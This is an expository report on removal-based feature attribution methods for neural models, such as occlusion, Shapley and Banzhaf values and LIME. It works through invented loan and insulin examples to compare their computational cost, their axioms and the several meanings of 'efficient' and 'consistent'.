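# Removal-Based Explanations of Neural Models: Computational Cost and Consistency

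## Explaining a prediction by removing parts of the input

Removal-based methods explain a machine-learning model's output by hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes. The result is usually an attribution, a list that gives each input feature a score. A feature is any removable part of the input, such as a word, a sentence, a patch of an image, or a column in a table. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explanation tools, work this way, as do many less familiar ones.

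Attributions let a developer check whether a model relies on the features it should. They also let a person affected by a decision confirm that it rested on acceptable grounds, or dispute it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe these uses in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, and warn that a good attribution reflects what the model has learned, which may not be worth acting on.

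Removing parts of the input requires very little access to the model. Gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, need the network's internals. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's interface can still delete a sentence from a document, resubmit it and compare the two answers. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this reasoning to a method much older than machine learning, John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing a case where some factor is present with a case where it is absent and everything else is the same. Making a factor absent is difficult with a neural network because most models can't accept an input with a missing part, so the removed part has to be replaced with something.

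### Coalitions and their values

The terms "player", "coalition" and "value function" come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might share what they earn together. Here the players are the input features. A coalition is a set of features left in place, so an input with n features has 2^n coalitions, including the empty and full sets. The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in coalition S are left in place. A model call is one run of the explained model on one masked input, and counting model calls is the easiest way to measure how much computation an explanation takes.

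Take an invented model with three features, A, B and C, and a single number as its output:

| Features left in place | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output v | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Either A or B alone raises the output from 0 to 6, and adding the other changes nothing. C alone has no effect, but having all three inputs raises the output to 12. For example, a model that screens loan forms might give six points if the applicant's income appears as a salary (A) or as a tax figure (B), and six more if both figures appear with a signed declaration (C). Removing C from the complete form halves the score, while adding it to a blank form changes nothing. The table gives the exact output for every combination of inputs, but it doesn't give a single number for C's importance because C's effect depends on which other inputs are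 present.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert and colleagues found 26 published methods that work by removing features, and showed that three choices define each one: how it removes features, which model output it explains, and how it summarizes the results. The choices are independent, so any combination yields a working method. Covert and colleagues built and tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new.

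The lecture slides *Removal-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022) illustrate the idea with two techniques that each remove one feature at a time. Permutation tests, designed for random forests (large collections of decision trees), shuffle one column of a data set and measure how much accuracy falls. Occlusion, designed for image networks, sets a patch of one image to zero and measures how much one prediction changes. The techniques differ in what they replace the feature with and which output they measure.

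The scores depend on which output the method tracks. Most methods track the prediction for one input, such as the probability of a given class, and the table above does the same. Others track the loss, which is the model's error against the true label, either for one input or averaged over a data set. A word that pushes a classifier strongly towards a wrong answer gets a large positive score when the method tracks that answer's probability, but a negative score when it measures how much the word reduces the loss.

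Removing every possible subset of n features produces 2^n outputs, too many to read, so explanation methods summarize them. Some remove one feature at a time, some average each feature's effect over many subsets of the other features (Shapley values), some fit a linear model to the outputs (LIME), and some report, instead of scores, a small set of features that suffices for the prediction.

### What goes in the hole

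In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based methods. In practice, choosing a value function means choosing what replaces the removed parts of the input.

| What replaces the removed features | What v(S) then measures | Cost of one v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, or a fixed padding or mask token | Output with that constant filled in | One model call |
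| The average value of the feature | Output with the average filled in | One model call |
| A blurred copy of the region | Output with fine detail gone | One model call |
| Draws from background data | Average output over unrelated fillings | One model call per draw |
| Draws conditional on the kept features | Average output over fillings that fit what remains | One model call per draw, plus an estimate of how the features depend on each other |

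Replacing removed features with a constant takes little computation, but the choice of constant is arbitrary, and even zero can carry information. Covert and colleagues replaced removed pixels with zeros in a standard set of handwritten digits, where black pixels already have the value zero. Every black pixel received a score of exactly zero because the replacement changed nothing, even though the empty gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9. Filling in the average has a somewhat better justification, because it gives the same result as averaging the model's output over realistic fillings if the features are independent and the model is linear. However, people seldom need an explanation tool for a linear model. Blurring leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains in the picture, and Covert and colleagues argue that it doesn't fully remove the original pixels because the blurred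 patch still depends on them.

Background data are real examples that supply values for the missing features. Averaging the model's output over these values gives the "marginal" value function, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where E is an average, x_S denotes the kept values and X_rest denotes values for the missing features, drawn without regard to the kept ones. With 100 background rows, our three-feature input needs 701 model calls: 100 for each of the seven coalitions with missing features, and one for the full input. The scores also depend on which rows are sampled.

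The "conditional" version, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages only over inputs that agree with the kept values. It is harder to compute because the conditional distribution is typically unknown and must be approximated across the coalitions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this with large pretrained models for tabular data. Older approximations assume a bell-shaped distribution or use a generative model to fill in the missing region. Another option is to train a surrogate, a second model that learns to match the first one's outputs when features are missing. Once trained, it needs a single run per coalition. It is also possible to train a separate model for every coalition, as Covert and colleagues did for a census data set with 12 columns and 4,096 coalitions, but this is impractical for larger inputs because the number of coalitions doubles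 with each added column.

These two versions can give different answers about whether a feature matters at all. Suppose a model outputs its first feature and ignores the second, and the two are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1 with even odds. We want to explain the input (1, 1). With both features removed, v is 0.5. If we keep only the second feature, background draws still set the first to 0 half the time, so v stays at 0.5 and the second feature gets no credit. Conditional draws always set the first to 1, because the second is 1, so v rises to 1 and the second feature gets credit even though the model ignores it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that, for Shapley values, a feature the model doesn't use always gets a score of zero with background (marginal) draws, but not necessarily with conditional draws.

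*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) says that whether this is a defect depends on the application. It works through one case in credit risk and one in biological discovery, and a different value function did better in each. This seems right. An applicant who wants to know which entries on the form moved the score is asking about the model, so giving credit to an entry the model didn't use would be misleading. A biologist who uses a model to find genes linked to a disease is asking about the data, and a gene that carries the same signal as its neighbour is a real finding even if the model used only the neighbour.

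Covert and colleagues lean towards the conditional version. They prove that, for a given data distribution, it is the only way to extend a model to partial inputs that obeys the laws of probability. (Filling with zeros also obeys them, but only for a distribution in which every feature is always zero.) The proof is a reason to prefer the conditional version if v(S) is read as a prediction made from partial knowledge, but someone who only wants to know how the model responds to its inputs has no reason to read it that way.

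*shapr* (2025), the paper for a software package that computes conditional values, explains that the original SHAP paper defined v(S) by the conditional average, but its estimation method computes the marginal average. So two analysts can both report "SHAP values" for the same prediction and mean different quantities. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two are equal only when the features are mutually independent.

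The usual tests of which explanation is better don't settle the matter either, because they also remove features. On the digits, Covert and colleagues deleted the top-ranked pixels first and measured how much the model's error grew, where a larger increase is better. In each test, the Shapley values computed with the same removal method as the test scored higher. When pixels were deleted by setting them to zero, Shapley values computed with zeros scored 10.3 and those computed with a surrogate scored 4.4. When the surrogate was used to delete pixels, the scores were 0.5 and 3.2.

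### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Removal-based explanations assume that the model's output on a masked input is meaningful. The common objection is that a half-blacked-out photograph, or a table row that combines data from two people, is unlike anything in the training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy status. If the pregnancy column is shuffled, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men.

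They also measured the error from shuffling in a simulation where the true importances were known. The output was a weighted sum of ten features. Five had the same weight, and two of those five were strongly correlated (0.9). For random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with equal weight, and often above a feature whose weight was a fifth larger. For linear models, it kept the right order. The shuffling was the same in each case, so the error came from how flexible models behave in regions where they had no data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) reran a version of this test, found that unrestricted shuffling again gave the wrong importances for the correlated pair, and proposed restricting the shuffles.

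Masking parts of an image can badly distort a model's predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Its predictions drifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the picture masked, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original subject. The team then ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. The agreement was barely better than between random explanations. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan on which covering irrelevant patches flips the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", even though the tumor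 is still visible.

Masking can make an explanation depend partly on the model's random seed. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with a mask token, so every explanation depends on the model's output for that token. Because the token never appeared in training, its output is determined by the random starting weights and the training settings, not by the data. This is a problem, even though the model really did produce the original prediction and only the features were changed, because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned.

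Their remedy is to train on masked inputs, so that such inputs stop being strange. They added to each training batch a second copy of every text, with only 5 to 50 percent of its words left in place. The resulting models lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary text, averaged over six data sets, and gained up to 22.9 points on masked text. The filling also stopped mattering much. In ordinary models it had mattered a good deal: mask tokens, or blocking the network's attention to the removed words, did best, while averaging over plausible substitute words, for all its theoretical appeal, was regularly more than 10 points worse. (That comparison uses accuracy as a stand-in for familiarity. A plausible substitute word can also lower accuracy by pointing to the wrong answer.)

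Jain and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they retrained ResNets on images with half the patches missing. Vision transformers hardly needed retraining, because they process an image as a set of separate patches, so unwanted patches can be left out entirely.

Retraining produces a different model, so if a bank has already refused a loan, an explanation of the retrained model does not describe the model that made the decision. Training on masks therefore suits developers who do it before release, and is no use to someone who can only send queries. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit a linear correction to its output scores, so that predictions on masked inputs better match predictions on complete ones. Fitting it took five seconds or less in their timing runs. It often reduced the bias more than retraining did when they fitted a separate correction for each fraction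 of the input masked, but a single correction usually did worse than retraining. The method needs the model's raw class scores, which some commercial interfaces do not provide. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) proposes a related correction after finding that common image and tabular classifiers are badly calibrated on masked inputs, meaning that their confidence is a poor guide to how often they are right. With both methods, the explanation's scores describe the corrected outputs, so a careful user would report the correction along with them.

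Once an analyst has chosen a filling and trusts the model's response to it, the table of values is well defined. With n features, it has 2^n entries. That is eight for three features, 1,048,576 for a sentence of 20 words, and about 10^59 for a picture cut into 196 patches, which is too many to compute. The analyst still needs to know how many of the masked inputs to try, and whether the explanation will hold if the random sample of masks, the input, the trained model, or the set of features left in place changes.

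## Occlusion, Shapley values and local linear fits

Occlusion takes the least computation of any way to get scores, because it uses only n + 1 of those 2^n entries. It removes each feature separately from the complete input and records how far the output falls. Feature i therefore scores v(N) − v(N∖i), where N is the full set of features and N∖i is the same set without i. With a constant filling, each entry takes one model call, so a sentence of 20 words needs 21 calls.

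In the invented loan model, where A and B are the two income figures and C is the signed declaration, removing any one of the three lowers the output from 12 to 6, so occlusion gives (6, 6, 6). These scores add up to 18, more than the output of 12, because removing any feature loses the six-point bonus for a complete form, and occlusion attributes the whole bonus to each feature.

### Grey squares and erased words

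Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether an image classifier was recognising the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. On a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. On a photograph of a car, the most active group of units in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering, but covering a wheel lowered the probability more than covering the lettering did, so someone looking only at those units would have picked the wrong part of the picture.

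An occlusion map depends on the size and shape of the covered region as well as on what fills it. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) reports that covering a single pixel has a negligible effect on networks that search telescope images for galaxies whose gravity bends the light from objects behind them. Its tests covered discs and five-pixel-wide rings instead, because the bent light appears at a characteristic distance from the centre. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a popular gradient-based method, compared occlusion squares from 10 to 90 pixels across and found 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

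With text, the natural window to occlude is a word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased one word at a time from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it). In the most accurate of their three networks, "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful" had the highest scores. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the prediction improved without them. These words helped to locate errors. One was "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence whose correct label was negative.

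Work on large language models usually calls the same calculation leave-one-out. A passage's score is the log-probability of the model's response given the whole context, minus its log-probability with that passage removed. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives this formula for AttriBoT, a tool that approximates such scores. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) keep a removed token's position in the prompt instead of deleting it. They average over every token that could fill that position, giving more weight to those that fit the rest of the prompt. This applies the previous section's conditional filling to text. It requires the model's token probabilities, which are easy to get from a model running locally but not from a chatbot.

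Even n + 1 calls take a lot of computation when a prompt has 100,000 tokens. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates all the leave-one-out scores together from random summaries of the network's computation, instead of making a separate call for each token. Apart from logarithmic factors, the work grows with the size of that computation divided by an accuracy setting, and the method calculates a few of the most variable scores exactly. It needs access to the network's internals, and because it is randomized, its scores can vary between runs, so it loses one of occlusion's main advantages.

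### Exact repetition and missed duplicates

Ordinary occlusion involves no random sampling, so a second run reproduces every score exactly if the filling is constant and the model is deterministic. But suppose the loan model no longer has its six-point bonus, so that the complete form scores 6. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the income, and C no longer has any effect. Occlusion therefore gives (0, 0, 0) every time, even though the prediction depends entirely on A and B. Revealing that dependence would require removing both income figures together, which ordinary occlusion never does.

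This problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same collapse in teams of AI agents, where giving each agent a clone reduces every leave-one-out score to zero. Long documents also contain duplicate facts, since reports restate their charts in the text and repeat key figures in summaries. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that 19.5 percent of the questions they could assess in one benchmark's test sample relied on a fact with an exact copy outside the location the benchmark had marked as evidence. Among questions on financial reports in a larger sample, the share was 54 percent.

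The team then took questions that four models had answered correctly and covered the marked evidence with a grey box, leaving a copy elsewhere in the input. Between 76 and 94 percent of the answers stayed correct. When the team covered every copy they knew of, 20 to 53 percent stayed correct. So for 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers, covering one region wrongly suggested that the model didn't need the fact. The samples were small (25 to 32 items per model), and two of the four models failed a validity check that the team had set in advance. That failure probably makes the effect look smaller than it is, because in most of the failing cases the fact was still visible somewhere in the input.

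Masking all the copies together largely fixes this. In three of the models, it cut survival from 76–86 percent to 32–38 percent, with copies found by an automatic search and then checked to make sure each stated the same fact. This is still occlusion, with the set of copies as the feature. Yuan and colleagues point out that no kind of masking can show which copy the model read.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, think zero is the right score for a duplicate. They score each passage by the information it adds about the output once the rest of the context is known, and they show that two exact copies then both get zero. They don't want repetition to earn credit, because a reader might mistake three copies of a claim for three independent sources, and an attacker could make an injected instruction look legitimate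 by repeating it. Those risks are real, but the formula goes further than they seem to want. In their illustration, two people tell a traveller to turn left, and they say the explanation should credit the first and give the second almost nothing. Their formula gives neither any credit if the advice is identical. A score of zero is useful for deciding whether to remove one passage, but not for removing every passage that scored zero.

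A high occlusion score can overstate how much a task requires a feature. When Li and colleagues removed single dimensions from the numerical vectors that represent words, they found that one dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, another dominated. Removing both and retraining restored the original accuracy. The original network depended on the first dimension, but the information was also available elsewhere in the input.

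### Averaging over orders and over coalitions

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, tests each feature in many different companies. Start with a blank input, add the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For the loan model with its bonus there are six:

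| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 12 because each order starts at the blank form and ends at the complete one. The averages also add up to 12. C scores less than A and B because it changes the output only when it is added last.

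Many orders test the same thing, since all that matters to a feature is which others are already there. Grouping the orders in this way gives the usual formula:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every coalition S without feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. An exact calculation needs all 2^n values in the table. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Shapley values*, put the practical limit at about 20 features, and beyond that analysts usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders or coalitions.

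The Banzhaf value, which grew out of a 1960s measure of power in voting systems, gives every coalition the same weight:

ψ_i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) · Σ_S ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

A feature's Banzhaf value is the average output over all coalitions that contain the feature, minus the average over those that don't. For the loan model, the values are (4.5, 4.5, 1.5), which add up to 10.5. Calculating them exactly takes the same amount of computation as calculating exact Shapley values.

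Occlusion, Shapley and Banzhaf all average the same differences and disagree only about the weights:

| Rule | Weight when neither other feature is present | Weight when one particular other is present | Weight when both others are present | Scores with the bonus | Scores without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 5, 5, 2 | 3, 3, 0 |
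| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4.5, 4.5, 1.5 | 3, 3, 0 |

Shapley and Banzhaf values both give credit to the duplicated income figures and split it between them. The two methods give similar results with three features, and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) says that their rankings are often similar in tree-based models too. Their weights differ more in larger inputs. With 20 features, Banzhaf puts 83 percent of its weight on cases where between 7 and 12 of the other 19 are present, because most coalitions are of middling size. Shapley puts 30 percent there, because it gives each coalition size the same total weight. This matters because a model's output is least trustworthy when half the input is missing. Occlusion has an advantage here that its critics seldom mention, because all its masked inputs are nearly complete.

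### What each axiom excludes

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Looking at a rule that violates only one axiom makes it easier to see what that axiom contributes.

| Axiom | Requirement | A rule that breaks only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the full output minus the output with everything removed | Banzhaf, whose scores for the loan model add up to 10.5 |
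| Symmetry | Two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score | Always adding features in the order A, B, C, which gives (6, 0, 6) |
| Null player | A feature that never changes the output gets zero | Equal shares for everyone, which still gives C 2 points when there is no bonus |
| Linearity | If v is the sum of two value functions, its scores are the sums of their scores | Banzhaf scores rescaled to be complete |

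Game theorists call completeness "efficiency", though it is unrelated to speed, and the SHAP paper calls it "local accuracy". Occlusion also violates it. The null-player and linearity axioms rule out far fewer methods, because any fixed weighted average of a feature's effects satisfies both, as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes.

Rescaled Banzhaf scores are not linear, as the loan model shows. Rescaling its scores to add up to 12 gives about (5.14, 5.14, 1.71). If the model is split into the six points for income and the six-point bonus, the rescaled scores are (3, 3, 0) for income and (2, 2, 2) for the bonus, which add up to (5, 5, 2). The scores therefore depend on whether the analyst explains the model whole or in parts. The Shapley value is linear, so it gives (5, 5, 2) either way. This is convenient for a model that averages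 the outputs of several others, because its explanation is the average of theirs.

The SHAP paper treated symmetry as redundant and held that three other properties were enough to single out the Shapley value. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a counterexample, a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1. The Shapley value gives each feature a third of the credit, but a rule that gives all of it to the third feature also satisfies the three properties.

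All four axioms require v(S) to be a single number, but a language model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same masked prompt. *llmSHAP* (2025) restores completeness, symmetry and the null-player property by storing the model's first output for each coalition and reusing it. A new run with an empty store could still produce different scores.

### Fitting a linear model to the outputs

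LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, looks for a simple points system that imitates the model on masked inputs. It gives each feature a number of points b_i, adds a starting value b_0, and chooses them to minimise

Σ_S π(S) · ( b_0 + Σ_{i in S} b_i − v(S) )² + Ω(b)

The bracketed term is the difference between the points system's output and the model's output for coalition S. The weights π(S) determine which coalitions matter most, usually those closest to the complete input. Ω penalizes large or numerous scores. The fitted points b_i are the attribution. The exact sum covers all 2^n coalitions, so in practice LIME fits the points to a random sample of them.

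LIME can reproduce all the rules above. Covert and colleagues show that LIME without a regularization penalty gives the Banzhaf value when it weights all coalitions equally, and gives occlusion when it weights only the complete input and the inputs with one feature missing. For the loan model, the occlusion fit must have an intercept of −6 to pass through its four points, so it predicts −6 for a blank form, which the model scores as 0. The fit describes the model only near the complete input.

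The weights that give the Shapley value are (n − 1) / (m · |S| · (n − |S|)), where m is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. These are infinite for the empty and complete inputs, so the fit has to match the model exactly on both, which makes the scores complete. With three features, the other six coalitions get equal weights, and the best fit is (5, 5, 2) with a starting value of 0. This fit is inaccurate for some inputs. For a form with both income figures and no declaration, it predicts 10, but the model gives 6.

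The usual penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute scores, and it pushes small scores to exactly zero. If we take equal weights for the loan model and set the penalty to 6 per point, each Banzhaf score falls by 1.5 and the result is (3, 3, 0). The explanation now omits the declaration, although leaving it off the complete form would halve the output. A short list is easier to read, but a feature may score zero in LIME only because the penalty was larger than its contribution. Analysts who use different weights or penalties compute different quantities, even with unlimited model calls.

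LIME-style fits, much like the Shapley value, split credit among duplicates. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite, which fits a sparse linear model to random deletions from a language model's context, on their documents with 128 deletions each. When the fact had a copy, the marked passage received about a third of the score of comparable passages without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. All the copies together received about as much as a single unduplicated passage, but a reader who looks only at the top of the list may miss them.

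### How much the axioms settle

The four axioms determine a unique rule, but Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that this does not make Shapley values the correct explanation and all other methods approximations to it. The axioms govern only the step from the table of outputs to the scores, and no way of averaging can repair a badly chosen value function. For instance, the null-player axiom does not guarantee that irrelevant features score zero. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that, when importance means predictive power over a whole data set, a common value function gives a feature zero only if it is independent of both the target and all the other features.

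Il Idrissi and colleagues would keep completeness, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study, and treat the rest as optional. That leaves many rules, since any set of probabilities over the orders of arrival gives complete scores. If the applicant always signs the declaration after filling in the figures, an analyst could average over only the two orders in which C comes last, and would get (3, 3, 6) instead of (5, 5, 2). Il Idrissi and colleagues also give a case where another complete rule, called proportional marginal effects, seems clearly better than Shapley values. A model adds two independent features and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. When the correlation is 0.9, Shapley values credit the ignored feature with 20 percent of the variation in the output, while proportional marginal effects give it no credit.

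Completeness also has critics. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact, and ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Literally, it means that if the features are added in random order, this one raises the output by 7.2 on average. But the feature may never change the output by that amount. In the loan model, C has a Shapley value of 2, yet adding it changes the output by either 0 or 6. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) likewise disputes the assumption that a larger absolute Shapley value means a more important feature.

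The scores also depend on what counts as a feature. If an analyst treats the two income figures as one feature, income gets a Shapley value of 9 and the declaration's value rises from 2 to 3, although the form and the model are unchanged. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues use the conditional value function to derive the same effect for a data set in which one column copies another. They warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could report different scores for a sensitive feature, depending on whether the auditor also listed a column that tracks it perfectly. Under the Banzhaf value, a merged pair always keeps its combined score, here 9, but the declaration's score still changes, from 1.5 to 3.

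Defenders of the Shapley value can accept most of this. Covert and colleagues prefer it because it divides up the whole output and still reflects how features interact, and they concede that the shortcomings of the alternatives depend on the use. There is also a good reason to treat all orders alike, since any other choice needs a justification. Restricting the orders to those that put causes before effects can remove the credit for a redundant column, but Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then become sensitive to how much the analyst knows about the causes. Sarpong and Commey make a more modest case for axioms in general. They argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and that stating the axioms turns an unresolvable dispute into a modelling decision.

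This more modest defence seems right. The uniqueness proof shows what an analyst gives up by choosing another rule, and sometimes the loss is small. A lender that must account for every point of a credit score needs completeness, so occlusion would be useless if its attributions totalled 18 points for a score of 12. An editor who wants to know which single sentence to cut from a summary doesn't need scores that add up, and can get the answer from occlusion in n + 1 calls.

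## What "efficient" and "consistent" mean

Papers on removal-based explanations use "efficient" in two unrelated senses. The lender might use it to mean that the scores add up, while the editor might use it to mean that the explanation needs only a few model calls.

Papers that follow game theory use "efficient" to mean completeness. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) treats an explanation as a function g that predicts the model's output on any masked version of the input. It calls g efficient on an input x if g(x) = f(x), where f is the model. For the invented loan form, the Shapley values (5, 5, 2) give the function "start at 0, then add 5 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C". This function is efficient on the complete form and the blank one, but not on the other six versions.

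Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, use "efficiency" for computational cost. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the SHAP paper, likewise speak of "sample efficiency" when a method needs fewer model calls to reach the same accuracy. Even Zhang and colleagues switch senses in an appendix on "computational efficiency", where they list running times on a data set of film-review sentences: 1,235 seconds for SHAP and 225 for one of their own methods. (Some of that gap comes from the software, since their code ran the masked inputs in parallel and the SHAP code ran them one after another.)

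A method can have either property without the other. Giving all 12 points to A is complete and takes two model calls, one on the full form and one on the blank form. Exact Banzhaf values require all 2^n outputs but are still incomplete.

Completeness also doesn't show that the individual scores are right. KernelSHAP, the estimator Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits the Shapley-weighted linear model to a random sample of coalitions. Its scores always add up exactly to the total, even when the sample is too small to divide that total correctly.

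Yang and colleagues' trade-off between "stability and efficiency" is different from the one in Zhang and colleagues' title, despite the similar wording. In Yang and colleagues' trade-off, an analyst can get steadier scores by using more computation. Zhang and colleagues' trade-off remains even when the analyst knows all 2^n outputs, because no simple explanation can match a complicated model on every masked input.

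### Repeating the same calculation

"Consistent" has even more meanings. A heading in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) reads "SHAP values are the only consistent feature attributions", while Zhang and colleagues call Shapley values "efficient but not consistent". Covert and Lee (2021) prove in *Improving KernelSHAP* that KernelSHAP is consistent. Each uses the word in a different sense, so the statements don't conflict.

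Perhaps the most natural meaning of "consistent" is that identical inputs get identical explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, makes this part of its definition of consistency. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a later review, traces the idea back to 1995 and remarks that few authors consider it explicitly. This report calls it run-to-run stability. Occlusion and exact Shapley values both have this property if the model is deterministic and the filling is constant.

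Covert and Lee use "consistent" in the statistical sense, meaning that an estimator converges to the correct Shapley values as the number of sampled coalitions grows without limit. This doesn't guarantee much about accuracy at the sample sizes an analyst can use in practice. In a variant of KernelSHAP whose error is easier to analyse, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. When Yang and colleagues explained restaurant reviews with 8,000 masked inputs each, at about two minutes per review, the rankings from different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.63.

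Stability doesn't imply convergence either. Fixing the random seed makes any estimator return the same scores, with the same error, on every run. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that replacing the background rows with a few cluster centres reduced the variation between runs, but that the scores could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. The clusters define a different value function, so sampling more coalitions would bring the scores closer to the Shapley values for the clusters, not to those for the data.

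### Removing features from the explained input

Zhang and colleagues call an explanation method consistent if it returns the same function g for every masked version of the input, a property called removal consistency. They motivate it with the example of a doctor using an AI system to treat a diabetic patient who has three positive test results, A, B and C. The system recommends 4 units of insulin and explains the dose with weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what it would recommend if the patient had only A and B. From the weights, the doctor would expect about 2 units, but the system might recommend 3 and give A and B weights of 1.5 each.

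Zhang and colleagues worry that such answers would make the doctor less confident in the explanations. But a doctor who never asks the follow-up question may be worse off, because she could do the subtraction herself and choose a dose a third lower than the system would have recommended.

This can happen even when the calculation is correct. Suppose the system recommends 1.5 units for A or B alone, 3 for the two together, 3 for C alone, 3.5 for C with one of the others, and 4 for all three. The exact Shapley values for the original patient are then 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Without C, they are 1.5 each for A and B. The values change because C partly duplicates the other tests, so it adds 3 units when it comes first but only 1 when it comes last.

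The loan model behaves the same way. For each version of the form, the table below compares the model's output, the output predicted from the original scores, and that version's own exact Shapley values.

| Features left in place | Model's output | Predicted by (5, 5, 2) | New Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 12 | A 5, B 5, C 2 |
| A, B | 6 | 10 | A 3, B 3 |
| A, C | 6 | 7 | A 6, C 0 |
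| B, C | 6 | 7 | B 6, C 0 |
| A | 6 | 5 | A 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | B 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | C 0 |

Without the declaration, a new explanation gives A and B 3 points each instead of 5. An analyst can keep the original explanation, which is removal-consistent but wrong for most versions of the form. The analyst could instead compute a new explanation each time, and its values would always add up, but they would keep changing. Every value in the table is exact and would be the same in a second run.

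Zhang and colleagues give a similar example from a sentiment classifier for film reviews. SHAP gave the word "very" a weight of 15.0 percent, but deleting it lowered the output by only 6.6 percent. The figures differ because a Shapley value averages over many coalitions, while the deletion tests only one. Occlusion would have given "very" a score of 6.6 percent. But occlusion isn't removal-consistent either. On the loan form, its scores for A and B drop from 6 to zero once C is removed.

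### Whether one explanation should cover every case

A fair objection is that a nonlinear model should get different explanations in different circumstances. The two income figures are worth less without a signed declaration, because only a complete form gets the bonus. Scores of 3 and 3 are correct for the unsigned form, and scores of 5 and 5 would misdescribe it.

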